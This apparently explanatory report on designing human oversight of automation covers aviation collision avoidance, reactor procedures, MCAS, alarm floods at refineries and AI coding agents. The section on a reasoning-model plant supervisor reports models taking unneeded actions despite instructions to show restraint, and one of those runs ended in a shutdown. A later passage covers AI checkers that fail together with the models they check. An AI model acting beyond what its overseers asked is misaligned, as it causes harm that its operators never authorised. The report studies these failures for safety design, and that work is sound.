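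A successor to TCAS, ACAS Xa, is now in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it was approved for European airspace in March 2025 and is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their equipment. FlightGlobal describes it as compatible with existing systems and says that pilots will see familiar displays. ACAS Xa computes its advice differently, but this does not by itself take the response away from the pilot. It remains a last resort for when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed. In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require officials to evaluate whether ACAS Xa could give advisories at lower altitudes than it does now.

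Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began using on its F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. Its designers ranked avoiding the ground third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so it waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

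Requiring approval for each action would defeat the purpose of this system, because the pilots who most need it are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 after a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. A supervisor who does not answer an ordinary proposal may disagree or still be undecided, but silence from a pilot whose aircraft is diving at the ground is evidence that the pilot cannot respond.

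The same reasoning applies to emergency automatic landing, over minutes instead of seconds. On some small aircraft, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio and lands. In December 2025, one of these systems landed a King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. The pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but chose to leave it running.

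### Different procedures in the same control room

An organisation can use different arrangements within one plant. Choi and Kim, of the South Korean university KAIST, recommend varying the automation of reactor procedures by type. They favour more automation in normal operation, because people's attention declines during long stretches of routine monitoring, and less in emergency procedures, to preserve the operators' authority and keep them involved. They leave abnormal conditions, which lie between the two, to case-by-case judgement.

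Operators of the small modular reactors that Choi and Kim have in mind have time to approve each step of an emergency procedure, because these reactors can stay safe for long periods without human action. One South Korean design, SMART, can remove heat from a shut-down reactor for 72 hours without operators taking any corrective action. Collision avoidance allows much less time, so its most urgent decisions need the most automation. Requiring approval for each step could also be dangerous on a nuclear plant that can't keep itself safe while operators decide.

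Choi and Kim also cite a simulator experiment by Schreck and others, whose results favoured consent over exception in an emergency. That experiment concerned workload and trust rather than how well operators catch errors. Choi and Kim have not yet tested their own framework with operators in a simulator, so their allocation is a reasoned proposal whose benefits have not been demonstrated.

### From approving to interrupting

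Software developers now make this choice when they use Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code on a user's behalf. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that the use of full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20 per cent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

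Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the program starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to actively monitoring them. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it starts.

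The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, observing that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 per cent of turns still went uninterrupted. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they missed, so its figures cannot show whether supervision improved. They also do not show that experience alone changed anyone's behaviour, because the people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early.

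Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may bring harder tasks. But the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) advised the opposite of this pattern, with machines given less authority over decisions whose consequences are uncertain or risky.

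The pattern is less alarming because most of these actions can be undone. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It used Claude to make these classifications, with limited information about what happened outside the conversation. Even if they are accurate, 0.8 per cent of a very large number of actions can include many that deserve a separate rule.

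### Five questions for each kind of action

The useful unit for these decisions is a class of actions with similar consequences, since one automatic controller may do both trivial and dangerous things. The National Research Council contrasts two actions in air traffic control. Handing an aircraft over to another air traffic controller has predictable, low-risk results. Sending the aircraft an instruction is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may misunderstand it. For each class, an organisation should ask:

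1. Is there time for a person to decide?
2. Can someone reverse the action, and how quickly?
3. What does a wrong action cost?
4. What does it cost to delay a right one?
5. Can the approver tell a right action from a wrong one?

If the time test rules out a human decision, the organisation can skip approval for that class. Otherwise, a simple comparison connects the remaining questions. Per-action approval is worth having, compared with letting the automation act freely, when:

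*p* × *d* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the approver catches, *W* is the cost of a wrong action and *D* is the cost of delaying a right one. Suppose that 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, each wrong action costs £10,000 and delaying a right one costs £100. Averaged over all proposals, unchecked errors would cost £200 each and delays would cost £98. The approver therefore has to catch at least 49 per cent of the errors to cover the cost of the delays. If each delay cost £10, catching 5 per cent would be enough. If it cost £250, approval would lose money even if the approver caught every error.

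The comparison leaves out the approver's wages and the correct actions that the approver wrongly refuses, both of which weaken the case for approval. It also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a single error could be catastrophic. For such actions, an organisation may require approval regardless of the comparison, or set limits that rule them out.

Reversibility affects *W*. If a supervisor can undo a wrong action within a minute, the result is a minute of harm plus the work of undoing it. This holds only if someone notices the error, and whether an action can be undone may depend on the circumstances. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia entered the wrong navigation point, and the aircraft turned almost completely around. Olson notes that they took nearly a minute to realise. Over flat country at cruising altitude they could have turned back, but they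 were descending among mountains, and the aircraft crashed.

A veto window delays every action by the full length of the window, whether or not anyone is watching, unless the supervisor can release the action early. The supervisor can stop an error only by looking in time and recognising it. If supervisors review 60 per cent of announced actions before the window closes and spot half of the errors among them, they stop 30 per cent of wrong actions. A veto window makes most sense when a short delay does little harm but waiting indefinitely for an absent supervisor would be worse than acting unchecked.

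| Action | Considerations that decide the matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent edits a file that has a saved earlier version | Easy to reverse, and a person can review it later | Exception monitoring |
| Coding agent emails a customer | Irreversible, cheap to delay and easy for the user to judge | Per-action approval |
| Reactor software takes a routine step with mild consequences | A short delay is cheap, but an unanswered request would hold up the procedure | Veto window |
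| Reactor software takes an emergency step while passive cooling protects the plant | Errors are costly, and operators have ample time | Per-action approval |
| Fighter pulls up to avoid the ground | No time remains, and the pilot may be unconscious | Automatic action, then return of control |

The hardest decisions allow little time and involve a damaging, irreversible action that the automatic controller often gets wrong. It may help to split the action, so that the automation takes a smaller, reversible step that gives a person time to decide on the larger one.

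Organisations are more likely to assume a value for *d*, instead of measuring it, than for any other quantity in the comparison. They can estimate it as Olson and Sarter did, by planting wrong proposals in realistic exercises and counting how many the approvers stop. The exercises should include proposals in which the automation does what the approver asked but also does something else, because the pilots missed those most often. If approvers catch very few wrong proposals, the organisation can improve the information they see, give the decision to someone better informed or restrict what the automation may propose.

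## Set limits the automation cannot exceed

An organisation can also restrict what the automation can do, whether or not anyone is watching. A responsible person authorises a class of actions in advance, with limits, rather than approving each action as it comes up. For example, engineers decide long before any emergency which measurement should cause a reactor's automatic trip, and at what value.

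People who set limits in advance have time to calculate, consult and test, but they don't know the details of each case. In the cost comparison for per-action approval, limits mainly reduce *W*, the cost of a wrong action. Limits tight enough to prevent every harmful action will also block some useful ones.

### The action envelope

An action envelope is the set of actions, with their limits, that a responsible person has authorised in advance. Suppose an automatic controller adjusts the chlorine dose at a water treatment works. Its envelope might look like this:

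| Dimension | What the authorisation specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | What the automation may act on | Chlorine pump 2 only |
| Size | The largest change, each time and in total | 5% per change, and never more than 10% from the operator's setting |
| Rate | How often it may act | Once every 15 minutes |
| Duration | How long the effect of an action lasts | The dose returns to the operator's setting after an hour unless the operator confirms the change |
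| Reversibility | How someone can undo the action, and how quickly | One command restores the operator's setting within a minute |
| Expiry | When the authorisation itself ends | At the end of the shift |

The limit on the total is easy to leave out. With only the 5 per cent limit and the 15-minute interval, the controller could raise the dose by 22 per cent in an hour and almost fivefold in an eight-hour shift without breaking either rule.

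The authorisation should also specify what the automation does when it calculates that it needs to exceed the limit. It could stay at the limit, ask for approval or hand over to a person. The limit needs to be enforced outside the software that chooses the actions, because otherwise one fault could both produce a bad action and disable the check on it.

### Flight envelope protection

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On the Airbus A320, the flight control computers normally hold the aircraft inside this range however far the pilot moves the sidestick. They limit bank to 67 degrees and load to 2.5 times gravity. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to prevent a stall.

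These are hard limits. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. But the pilot cannot exceed the limit in the rare case where that would be the better choice. The Boeing 777 has soft limits instead. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it. Because a soft limit leaves the final decision with the pilot, it protects less well against a confused pilot.

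### Interlocks and voting

Process plants use interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds or force an action when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, an interlock may prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests AI supervisors in a simulated chemical plant where interlocks stop production if the reactor reaches 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty. These interlocks don't diagnose the fault, so they are much simpler to test than the software that runs the plant. But they act late, and an emergency shutdown stops production and brings its own risks.

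For the most serious hazards, engineers build a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the equipment that normally controls the plant. A system with one sensor channel can fail to act when it should, or act when nothing is wrong. Adding a second channel makes one of these errors less likely but the other more likely. If either channel can trigger the action, the system rarely misses a real emergency but has twice as many sources of false alarms. If both must agree, one failed channel can block the action.

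A common solution is to install three channels and act when any two agree. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the vote goes wrong when exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

P(vote fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Suppose that each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing to act in an emergency and a 0.05 probability of acting spuriously over some period, and that any spurious signals overlap in time.

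| Arrangement | Fails to act | Acts spuriously |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two channels, either can trigger | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0025 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

Of the arrangements with several channels, only the two-out-of-three vote improves on a single channel in both columns, though it is not the best in either. It cuts failures to act by a factor of more than 30 and spurious actions by a factor of about seven. Engineers can also take one channel out for repair while the other two continue to protect the plant.

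### When the channels fail together

All these figures hold only if the channels fail independently. Three sensors may well fail together if they are the same model, share a power supply and were calibrated by the same technician. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that some fraction of each channel's failures affects every channel at once. If that fraction is one tenth, the shared failures alone have a probability of 0.001, and the chance that the vote fails to act rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0012. Adding more identical channels would not reduce the shared part.

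In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed out of Bilbao. Because their readings agreed, they outvoted the working sensor. As the climb continued, the flight envelope protection calculated that the wing was about to stall and pushed the nose down, although the pilot was pulling back. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. The voting and the hard limit both worked as designed, but neither could compensate for two sensors with the same fault.

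Software has this problem too, even when different people write it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that programmers had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs were difficult for everyone. In general, for two components:

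P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when situations that make one component fail also tend to make the other fail. Ghanem applies this to AI models that check the work of other AI models, and proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Suppose an automatic controller proposes a wrong action 2 per cent of the time, and its checker misses 10 per cent of the errors planted in a separate test. If the failures were independent, 0.2 per cent of proposals would be wrong and get through. If the real figure is 0.8 per cent, the ratio is 4, and the checker misses 40 per cent of this controller's errors, compared with 10 per cent of the planted ones.

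Buying the checker from a different supplier may not help if both companies trained their models on similar data. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof is more likely to fail in different cases from the model, but only for the kinds of error it covers. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the full claim that models from one family fail together when they write, defend and test the same software.

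### MCAS, a limit that started again

Boeing limited each action of a flight-control system on the 737 MAX but not their total effect. The aircraft's engines are larger and further forward than its predecessor's, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing added the system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it acted without the pilot's approval.

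The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. According to the FAA (2020), a single command could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilot could counter this with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the sensor was still giving a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of where it already was, and after several commands the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

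This sequence contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that a repairer had miscalibrated.

AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design* reports that Boeing defended the use of one sensor on the grounds that a trained pilot could recover quickly using established procedures. There was some evidence for this, since another crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, switched off the stabiliser motor and flown on to their destination. The FAA took this to show that an average crew could work out the problem, and after the first crash it responded with a revised emergency procedure. In nuclear regulators' terms, one crew's success showed that recovery was feasible, not that it was reliable.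 The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements.

After the second crash, the FAA required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. The redesign changed both the evidence MCAS needs and the amount it can do:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Two sensors that agree to within 5.5 degrees |
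| Activations | Could repeat while the reading stayed high | One each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold |
| Total movement | A fixed amount each time, with no overall limit | At most 2.5 degrees per activation, with a further limit that preserves the pilot's control of pitch |
| When the pilot uses the trim switches | Resets, then can issue a full command again | Pauses, then can use only what remains of the original command |

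Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from either of them.

With two sensors, MCAS cannot determine which one is wrong when they disagree, so it does nothing. This is acceptable because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If doing nothing were also dangerous, two sensors would not be enough. Comparing the sensors also does not help if both are wrong by a similar amount, as on the Lufthansa flight.

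The sensor problem has continued to affect the aircraft. The FAA certified the largest model, the 737-10, in October 2026, with what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

### A reasoning model with a fixed list of actions

MCAS followed a simple rule, but Alhazmi tested whether an action envelope could also contain a controller that works out its own plan. The controller was a reasoning model, a language model that goes through intermediate steps before answering. It supervised the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare control methods. The plant is difficult to run because its reactor is unstable without control and recycled material gradually spreads a change in one vessel to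 the others.

Ordinary control loops kept running the valves, which the model could not move directly. The model received a summary of the plant's condition whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It named a likely cause and chose one action from a fixed list. It could adjust nine settings (such as the target pressure), switch on control loops that engineers had already designed, start one of four prepared procedures (such as cutting production by a quarter), shut the plant down, or do nothing.

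A separate program, the validator, checked each proposal in up to two stages. The first compared it with fixed limits on the size of each change, the time between changes and the total number of actions. For changes to settings and control loops, the second stage simulated the next six hours with and without the proposed action. The validator rejected the action if it would cause a shutdown that would not otherwise happen, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or reduce an already thin safety margin for pressure or temperature. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. If the validator rejected the revision too, the system took no action.

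Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times for 48 simulated hours, with different measurement noise each time. In five scenarios, the right decision was to leave the plant alone. In another five, basic control would let the reactor pressure rise until an interlock stopped the plant. The other three required a change in the product that basic control could not fully deliver.

He compared the models with basic control alone, the full set of conventional automatic controls for this plant, and a scripted supervisor. The supervisor followed nine rules but had the same information, actions and validator as the models.

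| Supervisor | Runs without a shutdown (of 39) | Runs with unnecessary action (of 15) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

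The models and a scripted supervisor with nine simple rules both prevented almost all the shutdowns that basic control allowed. Full conventional control prevented as many shutdowns as the best models, produced more and never intervened unnecessarily. The models' clearest advantage over the scripted supervisor was in diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort ended 26 of 39 runs with the correct cause, compared with 3 for the scripted supervisor.

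The models acted in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, despite instructions to show restraint and a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. The validator did not prevent this, because it checked whether an action was dangerous, not whether it was necessary. Only one of the 40 runs ended in a shutdown, after GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have settled by itself. It took five actions in less than six hours, which set off a slow oscillation. About seven hours after the last action, a vessel ran too low and the plant stopped.

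Three of the models' 156 runs ended in a shutdown, even though the validator had passed every action that the plant carried out. The validator checked each action separately over six hours, but the liquid in the vessels built up or drained away over 10 to 22 hours. MCAS had failed similarly, through a series of actions that were each within their limit. Alhazmi recommends checking sequences of actions and comparing the plant's real behaviour with earlier forecasts. If the two diverge, control should pass to a simple automatic routine or a human operator. He would also block any action when the forecast shows that the plant will stay within its limits and meet its targets without help.

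Even these results required knowledge that no real plant would have. The simulation started from the exact values of all 50 variables that describe the plant's state, and it included the disturbance under way. Real operators have noisy measurements and often do not know what has gone wrong. Alhazmi chose this arrangement to rule out poor forecasts as the cause of the models' mistakes, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

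The model and the validator also used the same simulator, so a simulator error could affect both. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort still completed all 39 runs when Alhazmi removed the six-hour check, and then the whole validator. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the validator made that model safer, although the validator rejected more proposals from the other models. A check might still be useful for events that did not occur in those 39 runs, but finding out would require testing it on deliberately bad proposals.

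### Catalogues of safe actions

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for defending industrial networks. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. Cutting off a suspicious connection in an office may inconvenience one person, but in a factory it can stop production or interfere with a safety function.

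Ghanem proposes that the organisation write a safe-action catalogue before it deploys any automation. Each entry specifies the equipment an action touches, its security benefit, its side effects on operations, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, how to undo it and what to record. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to authorise, but an entry for "Block suspicious traffic" would also have to name the protocol, the devices at each end, the duration and the person who approves it. The same standard would also suit the containment playbooks that security teams use in office networks.

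A learning program chooses from the catalogue, and a separate "safety shield" checks each choice against fixed rules. For example, it blocks active scanning of fragile controllers and unauthorised changes to safety systems. If a choice fails the check, the shield substitutes a harmless action, such as leaving the defences as they are. Training also penalises unsafe choices, but Ghanem does not rely on this because a penalty only makes them less likely.

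In 1,000 simulated attacks on a factory with 74 devices, the attacker disrupted the physical process in 24.7 per cent of cases under the existing fixed defences, 7.1 per cent when fixed thresholds triggered the responses and 3.3 per cent under Ghanem's system. His system also produced 11 false alarms a day, half as many as the thresholds. But all the defences compared obeyed the same safety constraints, so the results show the benefit of choosing actions well and do not measure what the catalogue or the shield contributed. The simulation also assumed reliable monitoring data. A catalogue entry that is safe in normal use may become harmful if an attacker can trigger it deliberately.

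Ghanem recommends starting with a system that only advises, while operators record which suggestions they accept and reject. The organisation would then automate passive, reversible actions such as extra logging, but still require approval for disruptive ones unless someone had authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to create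 points at which a person can intervene. If a hazard would develop too fast for a person to intervene, the plant still needs an interlock or a separate safety system.

CISA and its partners also advise operators to set safe operating bounds and to decide in advance when poor performance should make the plant switch from AI to conventional automation or manual control. Their guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each operator. The choice of fallback matters as much as the threshold, since basic control did far worse than full conventional control in Alhazmi's simulated plant.

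## Decide which alarms reach a person

Under exception monitoring, the supervisor often learns about a problem from an alarm, so whoever decides what triggers an alarm also decides much of what the supervisor attends to. Process plants have been getting this wrong for decades, including in two refinery accidents 28 years apart.

On older wall panels, each alarm needed its own lamp, wiring and space, so engineers had a reason to leave some out. In a computerised control system, they can add an alarm by typing in a limit. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) warns that this ease can bury operators in irrelevant information when the plant is in trouble. Efforts to improve safety can make the overload worse. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) argues that the safety culture that followed the 1974 explosion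 at Flixborough in England contributed to the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven. Each new alarm looks like an easy precaution, and few people want to be responsible for removing one that turns out to matter.

Computerised control also made operators more dependent on alarms. A wall panel showed all its instruments at once, but a screen shows only the page the operator has selected. Without a good overview display, an alarm may be the only sign of trouble on the other pages.

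### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire, which shut down the crude oil distillation unit. By the end of the morning, the catalytic cracker was the only unit still running among those that unit fed.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes what happened next. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition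 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began.

The operators thought a closed valve was open, the reverse of the crew's mistake at Three Mile Island. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have exposed the error, but HSE found that the control room graphics did not give the necessary overview. The operators are usually said to have received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, which fits Process Engineering's figure of one every two or three seconds. The control system could rank alarms by priority, but engineers had ranked 87 per cent of them "high", so the operators could not tell which ones were critical to safety.

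A time test applied to each alarm separately might well have shown that the operators had enough time to respond. It would not have shown that the same few people had to handle all the alarms at once. But having fewer alarms would not have opened the valve. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

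HSE, as quoted in Process Engineering, recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

### A defined response and time to make it

The explosion led HSE to take a more critical approach to alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. HSE contributed to the guide, and EEMUA describes the later international standards as aligned with it. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the first edition of its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The second edition of the international version, IEC 62682, is IEC's *Management of alarm systems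 for the process industries* (2022), and the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

These documents treat an alarm as something a plant has to justify, design, document, test and keep under review. The most useful rule, from HSE's own principles, is that every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for operators to carry it out. An alarm with no response is only information, and can go to a log or another screen. If the response is always the same and requires no judgement, the plant may not need a person to make it. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a checklist for the oil and gas industry, covers alarms that prompt operators to do something the plant should have automated.

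The second half of the rule applies the time budget to the setting of each alarm. For a measurement that rises at a steady rate:

latest alarm setting = level at which harm begins − rate of rise × (response time + margin)

Suppose a tank overflows at 100 per cent and can fill by 2 percentage points a minute. If operators need 10 minutes to respond, including a safety margin, the alarm must sound at 80 per cent or lower. But if the level often reaches 85 per cent in normal operation, an alarm at 80 will keep sounding when nothing is wrong, and one at 90 will leave only five minutes. No setting works, so the plant has to slow the filling, speed up the response or stop the flow automatically.

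A plant can satisfy this rule for every individual alarm and still produce too many at once. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives typical limits for one operator, many of them taken from EEMUA's guidance:

| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms per day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

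An alarm flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* counts the flood as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* suggests that operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple. At that rate, an operator who needs a minute for each alarm would have no time left for anything else, and in the queueing model for approvals, a person that busy falls further and further behind.

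### A refinery that usually met the targets

By these measures, the BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had a reasonably good alarm system for most of 2022. On the morning of 20 September, a leak and an emergency shutdown of one unit led to a series of further upsets. A single console received 3,712 alarms in the next twelve hours.

At 5:41 p.m., operators were dealing with a vessel too full of naphtha, a flammable liquid, and one of them opened a valve to send some of it to another part of the plant. The naphtha filled a tower there, overflowed through a pipe meant for gas and reached a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The operator radioed workers outside at 6:17, after a second alarm had warned of an even higher level. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes.

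The first alarm was correct, and the system had colour-coded it as high priority, but the refinery had no written instructions for responding to it. The usual practice was to send someone to drain the drum, which did not stop the liquid at its source. While trying to deal with the high level, two workers released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 and killed them both. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

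Most of the refinery's monthly figures for 2022 were within ISA's targets, but a monthly average can hide a very bad day. The target allows a plant to be in alarm flood for one per cent of the time, which is 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, so a plant could spend seven consecutive hours in flood and still meet it. The table shows how quickly the figures changed.

| Period | Average alarms per hour | 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
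|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| 19 September 2022 | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September 2022 | 254.50 | 68.75% |

EEMUA's guidance for the period after an upset describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as likely to make the operator give up using the system. CSB asked ISA to add targets for the length, size and peak rate of individual alarm floods. CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025) records a vote on the status of that request, which remained open. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

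The refinery could also have prevented the overflow without relying on an alarm. During the plant's design, engineers considered an interlock that would close the naphtha valve when the tower was too full. According to a comment in the project documents, this was "good design" but not a required layer of protection, and the company never installed it. After the fire, the refinery automated the draining of the drum and stopped the naphtha valve from opening more than 41 per cent, which limits the flow to about a third of the valve's full capacity.

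### What each way of reducing alarms can hide

Engineers can reduce the number of alarms in several ways without removing sensors, but each way discards or delays some information that could be important.

| Method | How it works | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | Marks urgent alarms by colour or sound | An important alarm with too low a rank |
| Deadband | Keeps an alarm active until the measurement is well back inside its limit | Repeated crossings of the limit |
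| On-delay | Sounds the alarm only if the condition lasts for a set time | A brief event, and the start of a longer one |
| Off-delay | Keeps the alarm active for a set time after the condition ends | A brief recovery followed by a second problem |
| Shelving | Lets an operator hide a known alarm for a limited time | A known problem getting worse |
| Suppression | Removes alarms that are expected in the plant's current state | A separate fault with the same symptoms |
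| First-cause (or "first-up") alarm | Marks which of a group of related alarms came first | A cause that has no alarm, or whose alarm came late |

Prioritisation works only if people use the top rank sparingly. In a university dissertation, Hills analysed alarm data from two companies and found that the share of alarms ranked high was five to six times the limit in the standards. Even sensible ranking has limited value in a severe alarm flood, as the seven-minute delay at Toledo shows.

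Deadbands and delays reduce unnecessary alarms from measurements that hover around a limit. If an alarm sounds at 80 per cent with a deadband of 3 points, it cannot clear until the level falls below 77, so a level wavering between 79 and 81 produces one alarm instead of dozens. An on-delay of ten seconds filters out shorter disturbances, but it also leaves ten seconds less to respond. That hardly matters for a tank that takes an hour to fill, but it would be far too long for a collision warning that a pilot should respond to within five seconds.

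Repeated alarms can also help operators find the cause of a problem. At 6:30 p.m. on the day of the Toledo fire, one alarm sounded 22 times in a minute. It indicated high flow into the fuel gas drum through a pipe that normally carried only gas, which pointed to the source of the liquid. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. A deadband might have reduced the 22 alarms to one, but an operator could have missed that one too. A better display might show a single entry with a count of how many times the flow had crossed the limit.

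An operator had already shelved, or temporarily hidden, the tower's two high-level alarms as it filled with naphtha. This was understandable, since the operator was facing an alarm flood and had reason to expect the level to rise after opening the valve. But the list of active alarms then omitted the overflowing vessel. ISA's standard provides for shelved alarms to return automatically, usually after a set time, and allows designers to prevent operators from shelving certain safety alarms. At Toledo, alarms could stay shelved for up to 12 hours, although some had shorter limits and operators could not shelve others at all.

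Suppression can remove far more alarms than the other methods. When a compressor stops, dozens of measurements downstream may leave their normal range, and telling the operator about each one helps little. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes software that temporarily hides these expected alarms and leaves only the most relevant. But low flow caused by a leak looks the same as low flow caused by the stopped compressor, so suppression could hide the leak. Suppression also depends on accurate data about the state of the plant. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the reported position of the outlet valve would have used incorrect data.

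A first-cause alarm helps an operator trace a flood of alarms to its source. If a pump fails, the low-flow alarm may sound a second before the temperature and pressure alarms. But the first alarm does not always indicate the cause, because some sensors respond faster than others and some alarm limits are closer to normal operation. A slowly developing fault may cross no limit where it starts and trigger its first alarm elsewhere.

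### How much could redesign have helped?

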